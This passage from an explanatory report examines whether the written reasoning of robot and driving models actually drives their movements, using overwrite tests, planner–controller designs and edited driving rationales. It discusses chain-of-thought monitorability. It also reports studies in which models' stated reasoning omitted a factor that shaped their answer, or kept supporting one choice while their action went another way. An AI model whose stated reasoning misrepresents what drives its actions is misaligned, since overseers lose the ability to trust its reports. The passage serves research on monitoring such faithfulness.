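A likely reason is that the part of the model that computes the commands receives both the instruction and the trace, so a wrong instruction can still misdirect the movement when the trace is right. Contradictory texts might also confuse the model in a way that neither text would alone. Inserting the trace also duplicated the markers around the text, which may have done some harm. The researchers checked the effect of this duplication at one moment of one task and found only a small change in the first command, but they didn't measure whether it affected success. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

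The recovery also varied between tasks. With the right trace, success at turning on the stove rose from 3.3% to 90.0%, but success at putting the wine bottle on the rack rose only from 0% to 10.0%.

The condition with a correct instruction and a wrong trace also suggests that the robot uses both. If it acted on the trace alone, swapping the names in the trace should have hurt its performance about as much as a wrong instruction, but it still succeeded 76.5% of the time. However, the swap left some clues in the trace. One edited trace called for turning the knob on the cream cheese, which could only refer to the stove's knob. Some of the successes may therefore still have depended on the trace.

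Trinh and colleagues looked at recordings of five attempts in which the robot had a wrong trace while trying to turn on the stove. The robot succeeded in the three attempts where the trace named something that wasn't in the scene, such as a basket. In the other two, the trace named the cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the robot went for it and failed to turn on the stove. Five attempts are too few to establish a pattern. But most names on the list refer to objects that aren't in the scene, so the average loss of 20.8 points may understate how strongly a trace can redirect the robot.

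### Where wrong text does the most harm

The ten tasks come from LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks divided into several sets. Trinh and colleagues had earlier swapped object names in the traces for four of these sets, using a slightly different software setup.

| Task set | What the words have to settle | Success lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which of ten different tasks to do in one scene | 19.3 |
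| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to put on the plate | 6.2 |
| Long | Very little, because nearly every scene has only one task | 4.7 |
| Object | Which object to put in the basket | 3.2 |

Wrong text did the most harm where the robot could identify its task only from language. The loss was small in the Object set, even though the words have to name the object. Each scene in that set has only one task, so the model may have learned during training which object goes with which scene.

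An accurate reasoning trace can have little influence on a robot's movement if the image alone is enough to determine the action. Researchers who tested a model only on such tasks could wrongly conclude that it always ignores its written reasoning.

How much the written reasoning affects a model's actions also depends on the model. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of GraspVLA, another robot-arm model, in which the reasoning and the instruction specified different tasks. GraspVLA carried out the task in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never the one in the instruction. In some driving models, by contrast, the written reasoning has little effect on what they do.

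### Tasks that require written reasoning

If the text matters most when the robot has no other source for the same information, it should matter even more in tasks that the robot can't do without writing. In a related argument about language models, Scott Emmons and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people can monitor a model's reasoning when the model needs to write it down to complete the task. In their view, earlier examples of misleading reasoning came from tasks that the models could do without writing out their reasoning, so the text could be a rationalisation of an answer the model had already reached.

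*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that Emmons co-wrote, explains why some tasks require a language model to write out intermediate steps. The model processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. An early layer can use a result from a late layer only if the model writes that result as a token and then reads it. A long series of steps, each depending on the one before, must therefore pass through the text at some point.

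Emmons and colleagues supported the argument with an experiment. When they forced a wrong intermediate step into a model's reasoning, the final answer changed to match it. Trinh and colleagues ran a similar test on a robot, but the robot usually succeeded even with the wrong object names in its trace, so the trace was not strictly necessary.

Korbak and colleagues list several limits to the argument. A model may write down only some of its relevant reasoning. It could also use words in a way that people can't interpret, although current models mostly write as people do. Some harmful actions may not need much reasoning.

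The first of these limits is a practical problem, as Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found with a difficult medical diagnosis task. They selected cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without writing. They then compared its answers with and without one piece of information, such as the patient's sex. If p₁ is the chance of a right answer with the information and p₀ is the chance without it, the share of right answers that depended on the information is at least

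(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the information and 40% without it, at least a fifth of its right answers depended on that information. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers, but the written reasoning almost never mentioned that influence. The model needed to write to reach the diagnosis, but it could take the patient's sex into account without writing about it.

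A robot's trace could be incomplete in the same way. The robot might need to write down which object to fetch, but steer around a glass without mentioning it.

### Leaving out the text when the robot runs

For many tasks, robot arms don't need to write their reasoning before they move. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, trained policies on reasoning text and then had some of them act without writing any. In one method, the policy learned to write reasoning first and then to move. In another, it learned both together, but some training examples left out the reasoning so that the policy could also act without it.

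| Training | Writes before moving | Success on 90 simulated tasks | Success on a real robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning text | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Reasoning first, then movement | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Both together, with reasoning sometimes left out | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Both together, with reasoning always included | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |

In simulation, the best policy that skipped the text did as well as the one that wrote it. On the real robot, the best text-skipping policy kept about 70% of the benefit. With roughly 110 real-robot attempts per policy, the gap between 69.4% and 77.5% could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 60.4% and 77.5% probably isn't. Skipping the text also made the policies about three times as fast.

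Chen and colleagues also tested whether writing out reasoning helps only because it gives the model more time to compute. When they replaced the reasoning with meaningless tokens, average success in simulation fell to about 64%, lower than that of the policy with no reasoning text. This suggests that the benefit comes from learning to write something meaningful.

They suggest that the simulated tasks vary so little that a policy can absorb the reasoning during training and no longer needs to write it out. On the real tasks, which were more varied, the policy that had trained with the reasoning sometimes left out tended to pick up the wrong object or hit an obstacle when it didn't write out its reasoning.

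Lu and colleagues hid the text from the part of their model that produces movements and found no such loss on any of their four benchmarks. They object that Chen and colleagues' policies differed in their training as well as in whether they wrote text. The criticism is fair, but Lu and colleagues relied on simulations and recorded drives, so their results don't rule out a benefit for real robots handling unfamiliar objects.

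A policy that succeeds just as often without its text doesn't need the text. If engineers turn the writing on so that an operator can follow along, the operator may be reading a by-product of training rather than the reasons for the movement. Chen and colleagues show examples in which the robot succeeded although its trace contained false details. Someone who judged the trace by whether the robot succeeded would miss these errors.

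But text that a robot doesn't need can still influence it. A person who knows the way to the station can walk there without a map but may still take a wrong turn if given a bad one. Running a robot without its text therefore can't replace the overwrite test.

The argument from necessity fits robots best when they use text as memory. If a robot has to press a button a certain number of times, the current camera image doesn't show how many presses it has already made. Notes like those in Lu and colleagues' counting tasks supply the count, so a wrong note could cause a wrong movement later.

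### Checking the movement against the plan

A robot arm can write a good plan and then not follow it. In *Do What You Say*, Wu and colleagues found that their robot's plans were always right on one set of familiar tasks, and that most failures came from the movement. For example, the robot might write that it needed to pick up the soup, but then grasp the cream cheese instead.

They therefore added a check before each stage of a task. After writing its plan for the stage, the model produces ten candidate movements. A simulator runs each one to its end, and OpenAI's GPT-4o compares images of the outcome with the plan. The robot carries out the first movement that GPT-4o approves. The table shows the results for models trained on the largest of three sets of demonstrations.

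| Test | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Different camera angle and background | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar tasks | 38% | 53% |

The check can only choose among the movements the policy offers. With the smallest set of demonstrations, it didn't improve the success rate on new combinations of tasks, which was 18% without the check and 16% with it.

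The check tests only whether the reasoning and the action agree, but it also gives the plan a new way to influence the robot. If the plan named the butter instead of the soup, GPT-4o should approve a different movement, as long as one of the ten candidates picked up the butter. The plan would then help cause the movement even if it had no effect on the policy itself. Wu and colleagues didn't overwrite the plans to test this.

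If the plan is wrong, the check still favours movements that carry it out. The check also depends on good predictions. In these experiments, the simulator was an exact copy of the robot's world, but a real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them. GPT-4o sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object, especially when something blocked the view. Each of its answers took 7 to 10 seconds. Running the checks in parallel and spreading their computing time over the whole movement brought the average to 347 ms per step, compared with 147 ms for a single candidate.

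### Grip, path and force

These experiments mostly concern which object the robot goes for and which step it carries out. Trinh and colleagues recorded whether the robot achieved the goal, not how it moved, so two attempts could count as equally successful even if the arm took different paths or gripped the object differently.

The text also contains too little information to determine the movement in detail. In Zawalski and colleagues' system, the direction is one of 729 standard phrases, such as "move left". Each command consists of seven numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows

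256⁷ ≈ 7 × 10¹⁶

different commands. The written positions of the gripper and the objects narrow this down somewhat, but the model has to get much of the remaining detail from the camera image.

Writing may affect the arm's path. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the arm hit a pot when the policy didn't write, and rose high enough to clear it when the policy did. But this is a single example, and it only compares writing with not writing, so it doesn't show that the arm rose because of what the policy wrote about the height.

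Wu and colleagues' check has a similar gap, because GPT-4o receives images only from the start of the task and the end of the movement. It could approve a movement in which the arm bumped a cup on the way, as long as the cup stayed upright and the final position looked right. The images also wouldn't show how hard the gripper had squeezed.

Researchers could test whether the trace affects the arm's path by changing "move left" to "move right" in the trace and measuring the arm's direction in degrees, as they do in studies of people reaching for a target. To test grip, they could change the trace's description of how fragile an object is and measure the force. Until they do, an operator who reads "pick up the bowl" has some reason to believe that the text helped send the arm to the bowl, but no evidence that it can explain why the bowl slipped.

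## Robots with a slow language planner and a fast motor controller

A slip is often over before a robot could write a sentence about it, so many developers divide the work between a large model that plans slowly and one or two smaller models that move the body quickly. The levels resemble the outer and inner loops of skilled typists, except that engineers choose what passes between them. Some planners send the controller a sentence, which an operator can read, while others send a vector, a list of numbers from inside the network that a person can't interpret.

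### Three designs

The company Figure uses vectors in its humanoid robots. Its *Introducing Helix 02* (January 2026) describes three levels. System 2 interprets the scene and people's requests, and sets goals. System 1 receives camera images, fingertip touch readings and joint positions, and computes a target for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 turns these targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. Figure gives no rate for System 2, but a college reference page, VIPS's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, lists 7 to 9 times a second for the original Helix of 2025.

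System 1 receives a series of vectors from System 2, not the phrases Figure uses to illustrate System 2's goals, such as "Carry the bowls to the counter".

Figure released the newer Helix 2.5 in September 2026. PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), reports that it succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts at household tasks in 30 homes where Figure had collected no data. Helix 2.5 was trained from random weights, whereas Helix 02 built on an existing vision-language model, so the levels of Helix 2.5 may work differently from those of Helix 02.

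*π0.7* (2026), from Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, describes a model that passes both words and pictures to its motor controller. A high-level policy turns the task into a sentence for the current step, and a second network, the world model, generates a picture of how the scene should look at the end of that step. The operator can also specify the quality and speed of the movement. According to *pi models*, a third-party summary, the system generates a new picture when the step changes, or after 4 seconds if it doesn't. These details may soon be out of date, because the company plans to keep releasing its latest models through a service announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026).

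Google DeepMind's design has a planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, and a vision-language-action model for motor control, Gemini Robotics 2. The planner works out the steps, directs the motor model and tracks progress (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The motor model takes text and images as input, so the planner can instruct it in ordinary sentences.

| | Helix 02 | π0.7 | Gemini Robotics 2 |
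|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of the slow level | 7–9 a second in the original Helix | New picture at each step or every 4 s | Not in the announcement |
| Rate of the fast levels | 200 and 1,000 a second | Chunks; the earlier π0 started one every 500 ms | Not in the announcement |
| What the slow level sends | Vectors | A sentence, a picture, and labels for quality and speed | Text instructions |
| What a person can read | The request to the robot | Everything the slow level sends | The instructions |

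Parada also writes that the new model enables robots to "reason through every movement". This can't mean that the model produces a sentence for every motor command. The same announcement describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Three hundred decisions in five minutes would be one per second, while Helix 02's System 1 computes 200 sets of joint targets every second.

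### What changes when the link is a vector

Let o stand for what the robot senses and a for the movement. With a text link, the planner writes a sentence ℓ and the controller uses it:

o → ℓ, then (o, ℓ) → a

With a vector link, the planner computes a vector h, and a separate translator may turn h into a sentence s for the operator:

o → h, then (o, h) → a, and separately h → s

Changing the sentence ℓ can change the robot's movement, because ℓ lies on the path from the cameras to the motors. Engineers could delete the sentence s or replace it with unrelated text, and the robot would move exactly as before, because s is not on that path.

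A translation can still be accurate, but it can also lose or add content. It loses content if one vector makes the robot lift a mug by the handle, another makes it lift the mug by the rim, and both are translated as "pick up the mug". It adds content if a translator trained on people's descriptions produces "carefully, because the mug is full" when the vector doesn't depend on how full the mug is.

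A text link avoids both problems, but the controller may still respond to a sentence differently than a person would. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can*, one of π0.7's developers describes an early air fryer test in which the robot succeeded 5% of the time. After the team spent half an hour improving its explanation of the task, the robot succeeded 95% of the time. A person would probably have understood the first explanation.

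The sentence may also be redundant. During training, Physical Intelligence randomly left out parts of π0.7's input so that the model could work without them. If the picture already shows the mug on the tray, the sentence "put the mug on the tray" may add nothing. Similarly, DeepThinkVLA often succeeded even when its reasoning trace named the wrong objects. The overwrite test could settle whether the sentence is redundant if the picture stayed the same.

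### Teaching a controller what feedback means

In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) show that a controller can badly misread a clear sentence. They added a small fixed error, which they call a drift, to all of a simulated robot's motor commands, so that its hand kept veering off course. A large general-purpose model, usually Claude Opus 5.5, received recent camera images and a table of commanded and actual movements, and worked out corrections such as "push right, slightly".

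Simply adding these corrections to the robot's instructions lowered its success rate from 42% to 16% with a randomly chosen drift, and from 96% to 84% with no drift. The extra text changed the planned movement, but text with the opposite meaning changed it in the same way. Anyone reading the log would have seen an instruction to push right and might reasonably have taken it as the reason for what the hand did next.

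Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the feedback its own channel. The policy they mainly used has one module that predicts how the scene will develop and another that computes the movement. Only the movement module received the feedback, with learned markers to separate it from the instruction. They trained this module to produce a corrected chunk

a′ = a − δ

where a is the policy's original chunk and δ is the watching model's estimate of the drift. In about half of the training examples, they replaced the feedback with a description of some other drift and changed the correct answer to match. The same scene then appeared with different feedback and different correct movements, so the policy could succeed only by using the text. In effect, they built the overwrite test into the training.

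| How the policy received the feedback | Success with a constant drift | Success with a random drift |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 9% | 42% |
| In the instruction, without training | 0% | 16% |
| Trained, both modules receive it | 2% | 42% |
| Trained, only the movement module receives it | 22% | 53% |
| The same, with markers | 47% | 56% |
| The same, with replaced feedback in training | 82% | 80% |
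| The same, with eight times as many training episodes | 87% | 84% |

After the full training, the policy's movements changed in the direction the feedback described, and the change reversed when the feedback did. The match between the two directions was 0.95, where 1 is perfect. This is strong evidence that a sentence can control a detail of movement, whereas earlier experiments with robot arms mostly tested control over the choice of object.

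The feedback could be a true reason for the correction even when it described the fault poorly. The watching model's first estimates scored only 0.72 to 0.82 for agreement with the direction of the real drift, but the policy still followed them. Any diagnosis the model writes, such as that the motors have a constant fault, needs a separate check because it doesn't reach the policy. A fixed template turns the model's estimate into feedback that contains only directions and rough sizes.

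Feedback from a language model that received only the table of movements, without any view of the robot, raised success to 78% when the drift was constant and 76% when it was random. So a planner can report usefully on fine movements if engineers send it a record of them.

*RoboThink* also lets the watching model rewrite the instruction, for instance when the user says "the milk, not the butter". With the corrected instruction alone, the policy completed the right task only 7% of the time after three chunks of the wrong one. It succeeded 91% of the time when the robot first retraced its movements with the gripper open and then followed the new instruction.

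The approach also worked on NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, in which a vision-language network feeds a separate part that generates movements. The success rate rose from 2% to 53% with a constant drift and from 24% to 70% with a random one. All of these results come from simulation, and the robot had to hold still for about 8 seconds each time it consulted the monitoring model. That delay may be acceptable for a persistent fault in an arm but is far too long for responding to a glass that is already falling.

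### Reasoning without words

Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) remove words from the reasoning altogether. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, they argue that text is too coarse for control. A written step such as "first complete subtask 1" covers many chunks of movement, so it gives little guidance on the movement the robot needs now. Words are also bad at conveying exact positions and shapes. Their model computes up to two "thoughts", each compressed into 128 numbers, and uses them to plan the next 16 movement steps without ever turning them into text.

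Some arithmetic shows how much a translation might leave out. Even if each of the 256 numbers could take only four distinguishable values, there would be

4²⁵⁶ ≈ 10¹⁵⁴

possible combinations. Ten words chosen from a vocabulary of 1,000 allow 10³⁰. The model surely uses only a tiny fraction of the combinations, and many differences between them may not matter to the movement. But a short sentence has room for far fewer distinctions than the vectors do.

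The vectors seem to help. Wu, Matsushima and Ota report that, on two real robots, average success on the steps of each task was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than with the earlier model π0.5. In simulation, success with objects in unfamiliar positions rose from 26.8% to 39.3%, and removing the thoughts lowered it again.

They also call this reasoning verifiable because, during training, a second copy of the model has to predict the right movements from the same vectors. The second copy's weights are a running average of the first copy's. This checks that another network can use the reasoning, but it doesn't help a person find out what the reasoning is.

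People can at least plot the vectors. In one test, a robot was reaching for green socks on its left when someone threw them to its right. On a plot that compressed the vectors into a few dimensions, they at first followed a path like those from runs with the socks on the left, then ended near those from runs with the socks on the right. This fits the translation "the socks have moved, so I'll go right", but the vectors depend on the camera images and would probably have changed with the scene even if that translation were wrong. A better test would be to leave the socks on the left, insert the vectors from a run with the socks on the right, and see which way the arm goes.

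### Clearing a table, level by level

Suppose a humanoid robot has to clear a mug, a plate and a glass from a table. Its planner writes a sentence for each step and updates it at least every 4 seconds, as π0.7 does with its pictures. The robot also has two fast levels like those of Helix 02. This combination is invented, but it shows what a person could truthfully say about each level.

| Level | A statement that could be true | How to test it | Where words run out |
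|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, every 4 s | "The hand went to the mug because the current step was to put the mug on the tray." | Change "mug" to "plate" in the same scene and see whether the hand goes to the plate. | The sentence doesn't explain why the mug came before the plate. |
| Movement controller, 200 a second | "The hand went round the glass because the glass was in the way." | Remove the glass and see whether the path straightens. | Nobody can give a separate reason for each point on the path or each change in grip. |
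| Balance controller, 1,000 a second | "The robot leaned back because the load pulled its arm forward." | Hang the same weight from the hand without a mug. | A single command lasts a millisecond and depends on every joint at once. |

The planner could also write a reason for starting with the mug, such as "the mug is closest to the edge". That claim would need its own test, for example by moving the mug to the middle of the table and seeing whether the planner still chose it first.

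The experimenter supplies the explanation for the movement controller's behavior, because the controller produces no text and the planner's sentence didn't mention the glass. If the planner later adds "I went round the glass", it may well be right, but only because its images show a glass and a curved path.

The design of Helix 02's balance controller, System 0, rules out some explanations without a test. System 0 receives joint states, body motion and targets from System 1, but no camera images, so "It leaned back because it saw that the mug was full" can't be a direct reason for anything it does. A full mug could still affect System 0 through the extra weight on the arm, or because System 1 detected the mug and changed the targets it sends.

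### A slip between two updates

Suppose the mug starts to slip one second after the planner has written "put the mug on the tray". According to Figure, the fingertip sensors can detect a force of three grams, and System 1 computes new targets every 5 ms. System 1 could tighten the fingers almost at once, or open them and grasp the mug again. If the planner's next update comes three seconds after the slip begins, System 1 will have computed 600 sets of targets by then. The planner's next image may show only a mug in a hand, with no sign that it slipped.

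If someone then asks what happened, a planner that receives only images might truthfully answer that the robot is carrying the mug to the tray. It might also answer that nothing went wrong, because it did not detect the slip. If it says "I tightened my grip because the mug slipped", it is guessing, unless engineers have given it the touch readings.

Engineers could get a better answer from the robot's records by feeding the recorded inputs back into the controller, but with the touch readings during the slip replaced by the steady readings from just before it. If the controller no longer tightens the fingers, the touch readings caused the grip to tighten. "The grip tightened because the fingertips felt the mug slip" would then be a faithful explanation, although the robot had no such sentence when it acted. The test wouldn't explain the exact force. Engineers could measure how much the force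 changes with each touch reading, but the result would be a graph or a formula.

If the planner sends vectors 7 to 9 times a second, it is harder to tell whether the planner or the motor controller made the decision. The vectors arrive 110 to 140 ms apart, and the controller sends 22 to 29 sets of joint targets in that time. The fingers could tighten before the next vector, but regrasping the mug might take a second, long enough for several vectors to arrive. To test whether regrasping depends on these new vectors, engineers could repeat the slip in simulation with the vector frozen at its earlier value. If the robot still regrasped the mug, it didn't need a new decision from the planner.

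Figure's *Helix* describes System 1 adjusting to a partner robot's movements while keeping to System 2's goal. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that in a video of Helix 2.5 tidying a room, the robot failed to grasp the last object and tried again from another angle. A viewer can't tell from the video whether this was a deliberate change of plan, as it appears to be, or just a fast controller responding to an empty hand.

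### Choosing what to pass

The main advantage of text over a set of 256 numbers is that people can correct it as well as read it. An operator can coach π0.7 through an unfamiliar task one step at a time, and these sessions can then train the high-level policy to give the steps itself, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

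A planner can produce a vector faster than a text instruction, because it can compute a vector in a single pass. But the 8-second delays in *RoboThink* come from consulting a large model about a table of measurements, and a short instruction from a smaller planner should take much less time. A goal also usually lasts for several seconds, so delay is less of a problem when using text to choose goals than when using it to control movements.

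The coarseness of verbal descriptions is harder to avoid. "Push right, slightly" worked because a drift has a direction and a size, and because the researchers trained the policy on that vocabulary. The shape of a hand around a wet mug can't be described so briefly. Pictures like π0.7's are a useful compromise because a person can check where the mug should end up, but they don't show how hard to hold it.

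A designer could have the planner send the controller a sentence stating the goal and a vector describing how to move. But the vector may also come to encode the goal, and the robot would then ignore the sentence while the operator still trusted it. To check for this, engineers would need to change the sentence while holding the vector fixed, see whether the robot's behavior changes to match, and repeat the test whenever they retrained the planner or the controller. With that check, a text link seems worth the delay for choosing which object to move and where to put it. For grip and balance, a text link would slow the robot and still leave out most of what determines the movement.

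## Driving models: whether the path follows the stated reason

Several driving models write a reason in ordinary words and then compute a path for the car. Researchers can therefore rewrite the reason and see whether the path changes. When they did this with four models, the paths usually changed very little.

### A reason and a path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are the best-known example. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a version that receives images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion, writes a sentence such as "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps", and then computes 64 future positions, a tenth of a second apart. In a test car, this took 99 ms. The part that computes the path has access to the sentence, the images and the motion record, so it can use the sentence but doesn't have to.

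*Alpamayo-R1* calls the reasoning a "functional component" that improves driving. The model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that only produced paths. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often.

NVIDIA makes stronger claims for Alpamayo 2 Super, which it released in August 2026. NVIDIA says that the reasoning gives insight into why the model made a decision, and that developers can use it to diagnose whether a failure began in perception, in reasoning or in producing the movement. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* describes the models' decisions as "inspectable and auditable for safety validation".

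These claims require the stated reasons to be faithful, because a reason can't show where a failure began unless it reports what produced the path. The *TacitVLA* experiments showed that better driving is not evidence of faithfulness. The model's score of 0.433 on NVIDIA's reasoning benchmark, compared with 0.414 for an earlier model, is not evidence either, because the benchmark rates the text and not its effect on the path.

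NVIDIA also intends the large models mainly as teachers that developers can use to train smaller models that run in the car. Even a faithful reason from the teacher would explain only the teacher's path, and the smaller model might choose the same path for another reason.

### Training without the reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested how much reasoning contributes to planning by leaving it out of training. They used about 50,000 scenes from recordings of human drivers, each with images from eight cameras and text giving the car's speed, its positions over the past three seconds and the next point on its route. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning and then the car's positions over the next three seconds. They trained other versions without some of this material.

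The table gives their scores out of 100, both for matching the recorded driving and for driving in simulation.

| Version of the model | Match to recorded driving | Driving in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| No reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| No past positions | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| No text about motion or route | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Removing the reasoning didn't lower either score, while removing the text about motion and route lowered one by 38 points and the other by 13. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because images from a single moment don't show how fast a car is moving, and no image shows where the passenger wants to go.

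More surprisingly, a model with no images drove as well as the others. In scenes where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross, it matched the recorded driving slightly better than the complete model (90.8 against 90.1). It couldn't detect the pedestrian, but its text presumably described a car that a human driver had already slowed or stopped.

Song and colleagues also gave a trained model false information about its motion. When they mirrored the sideways part of the car's past path, the planned path switched sides, but in every sample they inspected, the written reasoning still supported the original side. In another test, they added a sideways speed equal to a tenth of the car's forward speed. The end of the planned path moved an average of 5.9 metres, about twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car.

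They conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the path. They also measured how much attention the network paid to each part of its input while producing the path, but this evidence is weaker. In the final layer, 27% of the attention went to the text about motion and route, 19% to the reasoning and less than 2% to the images. But in the earlier layers they sampled, the reasoning received more attention than the motion and route text. Attention is also a poor measure of influence, since a network can attend to a word without that word affecting its output.

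### What training experiments leave open

Comparing scores from models trained separately with and without reasoning can't show whether the complete model depends on what it writes, because the model without reasoning may have learned a different way to produce an equally good path.

Song and colleagues therefore also took a model they had already trained and replaced the driving decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The model's score for matching the recorded driving barely changed, from 92.56 to 92.39, and its score in simulation fell from 92.38 to 92.17.

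This is better evidence, but a score can miss a change of path. The score for matching recorded driving combines several pass-or-fail checks, and a path can be a few metres off and still pass them all. The false decision could therefore have moved the path noticeably without lowering the score. Measuring how far the path moved would be a more sensitive test.

### Rewriting the reason

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Gabriel Manalu and colleagues tested whether a driving model's path follows its stated reasoning. They ran two Alpamayo models, plus AutoVLA and ORION, on recorded scenes. Each model first wrote its reasoning and computed a path. The researchers then edited the reasoning and had the model compute the path again from the same images and motion record.

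Three of the edits changed the meaning. In one, a language model rewrote the decision, so that "nudge left" became "nudge right". Another negated the decision with a fixed template, and a third inserted a decision from a different scene. Two other edits removed the meaning, one by deleting the text and the other by replacing it with filler of the same length.

A path might also shift because the wording changed, even if the meaning did not. To allow for this, Manalu and colleagues paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

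effect of an edit = d(edit) − d(paraphrase)

Here d is the average distance between matching points on the new path and the path from the model's own text. For comparison, the researchers measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the results in metres.

| Model and scenes | Deleted | Filler | Other scene's decision | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
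| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

Changing the meaning of the stated reason affected Alpamayo-1.5 the most. Its path moved by 0.64 metres when the stated decision was the opposite of its own, which is 19.46% of the effect of blanking its cameras.

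AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to false text. A model that has always had text before the path may behave oddly without it, so this difference doesn't show that they needed the content of their reasoning. Telling ORION to do the opposite had no more effect than a paraphrase.

Alpamayo-1.5 showed the reverse pattern. Deleting its reasoning moved the path barely more than paraphrasing it did, but all three edits that changed the meaning moved the path by about half a metre or more. The model seems able to plan without its reasoning but can still be misled by false reasoning. A training experiment could easily miss this kind of influence.

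Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so an effect a fifth as large isn't negligible. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing it did. A sideways shift of that size would be more than half the width of a typical lane. But the published figures give only the distance between paths, not the direction of the change, so we can't tell from them whether the model passes the overwrite test.

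A driving model also shouldn't always follow the text when the text is wrong. If the text calls for a nudge to the left and there is a truck there, the model should avoid the truck. Under Foutter and colleagues' strictest standard, this would be unfaithful, because the images overrode the stated manoeuvre. Ignoring the text may be safer, but then an engineer can't treat it as the reason for the path.

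### Agreement without influence

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' unedited reasoning matched their paths. In scenes where a model wrote that it would go left or right, they recorded which side the path ended on. The table compares these results with the largest effect of changing the reasoning's meaning, expressed as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras.

| Model and scenes | Path ended on the stated side | Largest effect of changed meaning |
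|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 8% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | 10% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 19% |

ORION named a side too rarely for a useful result.

AutoVLA's text matches its path in about nine scenes out of ten but has little effect on the path. An engineer who checked only whether the two agreed might wrongly conclude that the text determined the path.

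The text and the path probably match because they have common causes. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction along with its images and recent motion. If the instruction is to turn left, the model can write "left" and plan a left turn without using the text to plan it.

The Alpamayo models' text affects the path more but matches it less. Alpamayo-1.5's result is about what 155 coin tosses would produce. The model's path often seems to contradict its text, but part of the mismatch may come from how the researchers measured direction.

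### Small nudges on bending roads

The Alpamayo models often describe small movements, such as a nudge to the right to clear some barricades. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the sideways position of the path's last point, more than six seconds ahead, without correcting for the curve of the road. On a road that curves right, a car could nudge left within its lane and still end up to the right of where it started.

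A very gentle bend is enough. On a bend of radius R, a car that travels a distance s moves sideways by roughly

s² / (2R)

At 10 metres per second, a car covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. Over that distance, a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, which looks almost straight, would move the car about 2 metres sideways, enough to hide a half-metre nudge. The end of the path would also not show the nudge if the car steered around a parked truck and then returned to the middle of its lane.

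This objection applies less to AutoVLA's result. On DriveLM, the median endpoints of its "left" and "right" paths were 7.06 metres apart, so many of these paths were probably turns at junctions. Comparing AutoVLA with the Alpamayo models therefore partly means comparing large turns with small nudges.

However, bends alone can't easily explain the whole result. If roads curve left and right about equally often, the bends should roughly cancel out, and "left" paths should still end further left on average than "right" paths, by about twice a typical nudge. The median difference was 0.27 metres for Alpamayo-R1 and only 0.01 metres for Alpamayo-1.5. But with 155 scenes and endpoints that vary by several metres, chance could hide a difference of about half a metre, and cars that return to their lane would reduce the difference further.

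The result shows that Alpamayo-1.5's stated direction gives almost no information about where the car will be six seconds later, though the 84 scenes in which its path ended on the wrong side may not all be contradictions.

A better test would compare two paths through the same scene. If the sideways position at the end is the bend plus the nudge, then

(bend + nudge after "left") − (bend + nudge after "right") = difference between the nudges

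The bend cancels out. Manalu and colleagues already have suitable pairs of paths, because rewriting the decision often reversed the direction. They would only need to report which way each path moved and how far.

### Erasing the object in the reason

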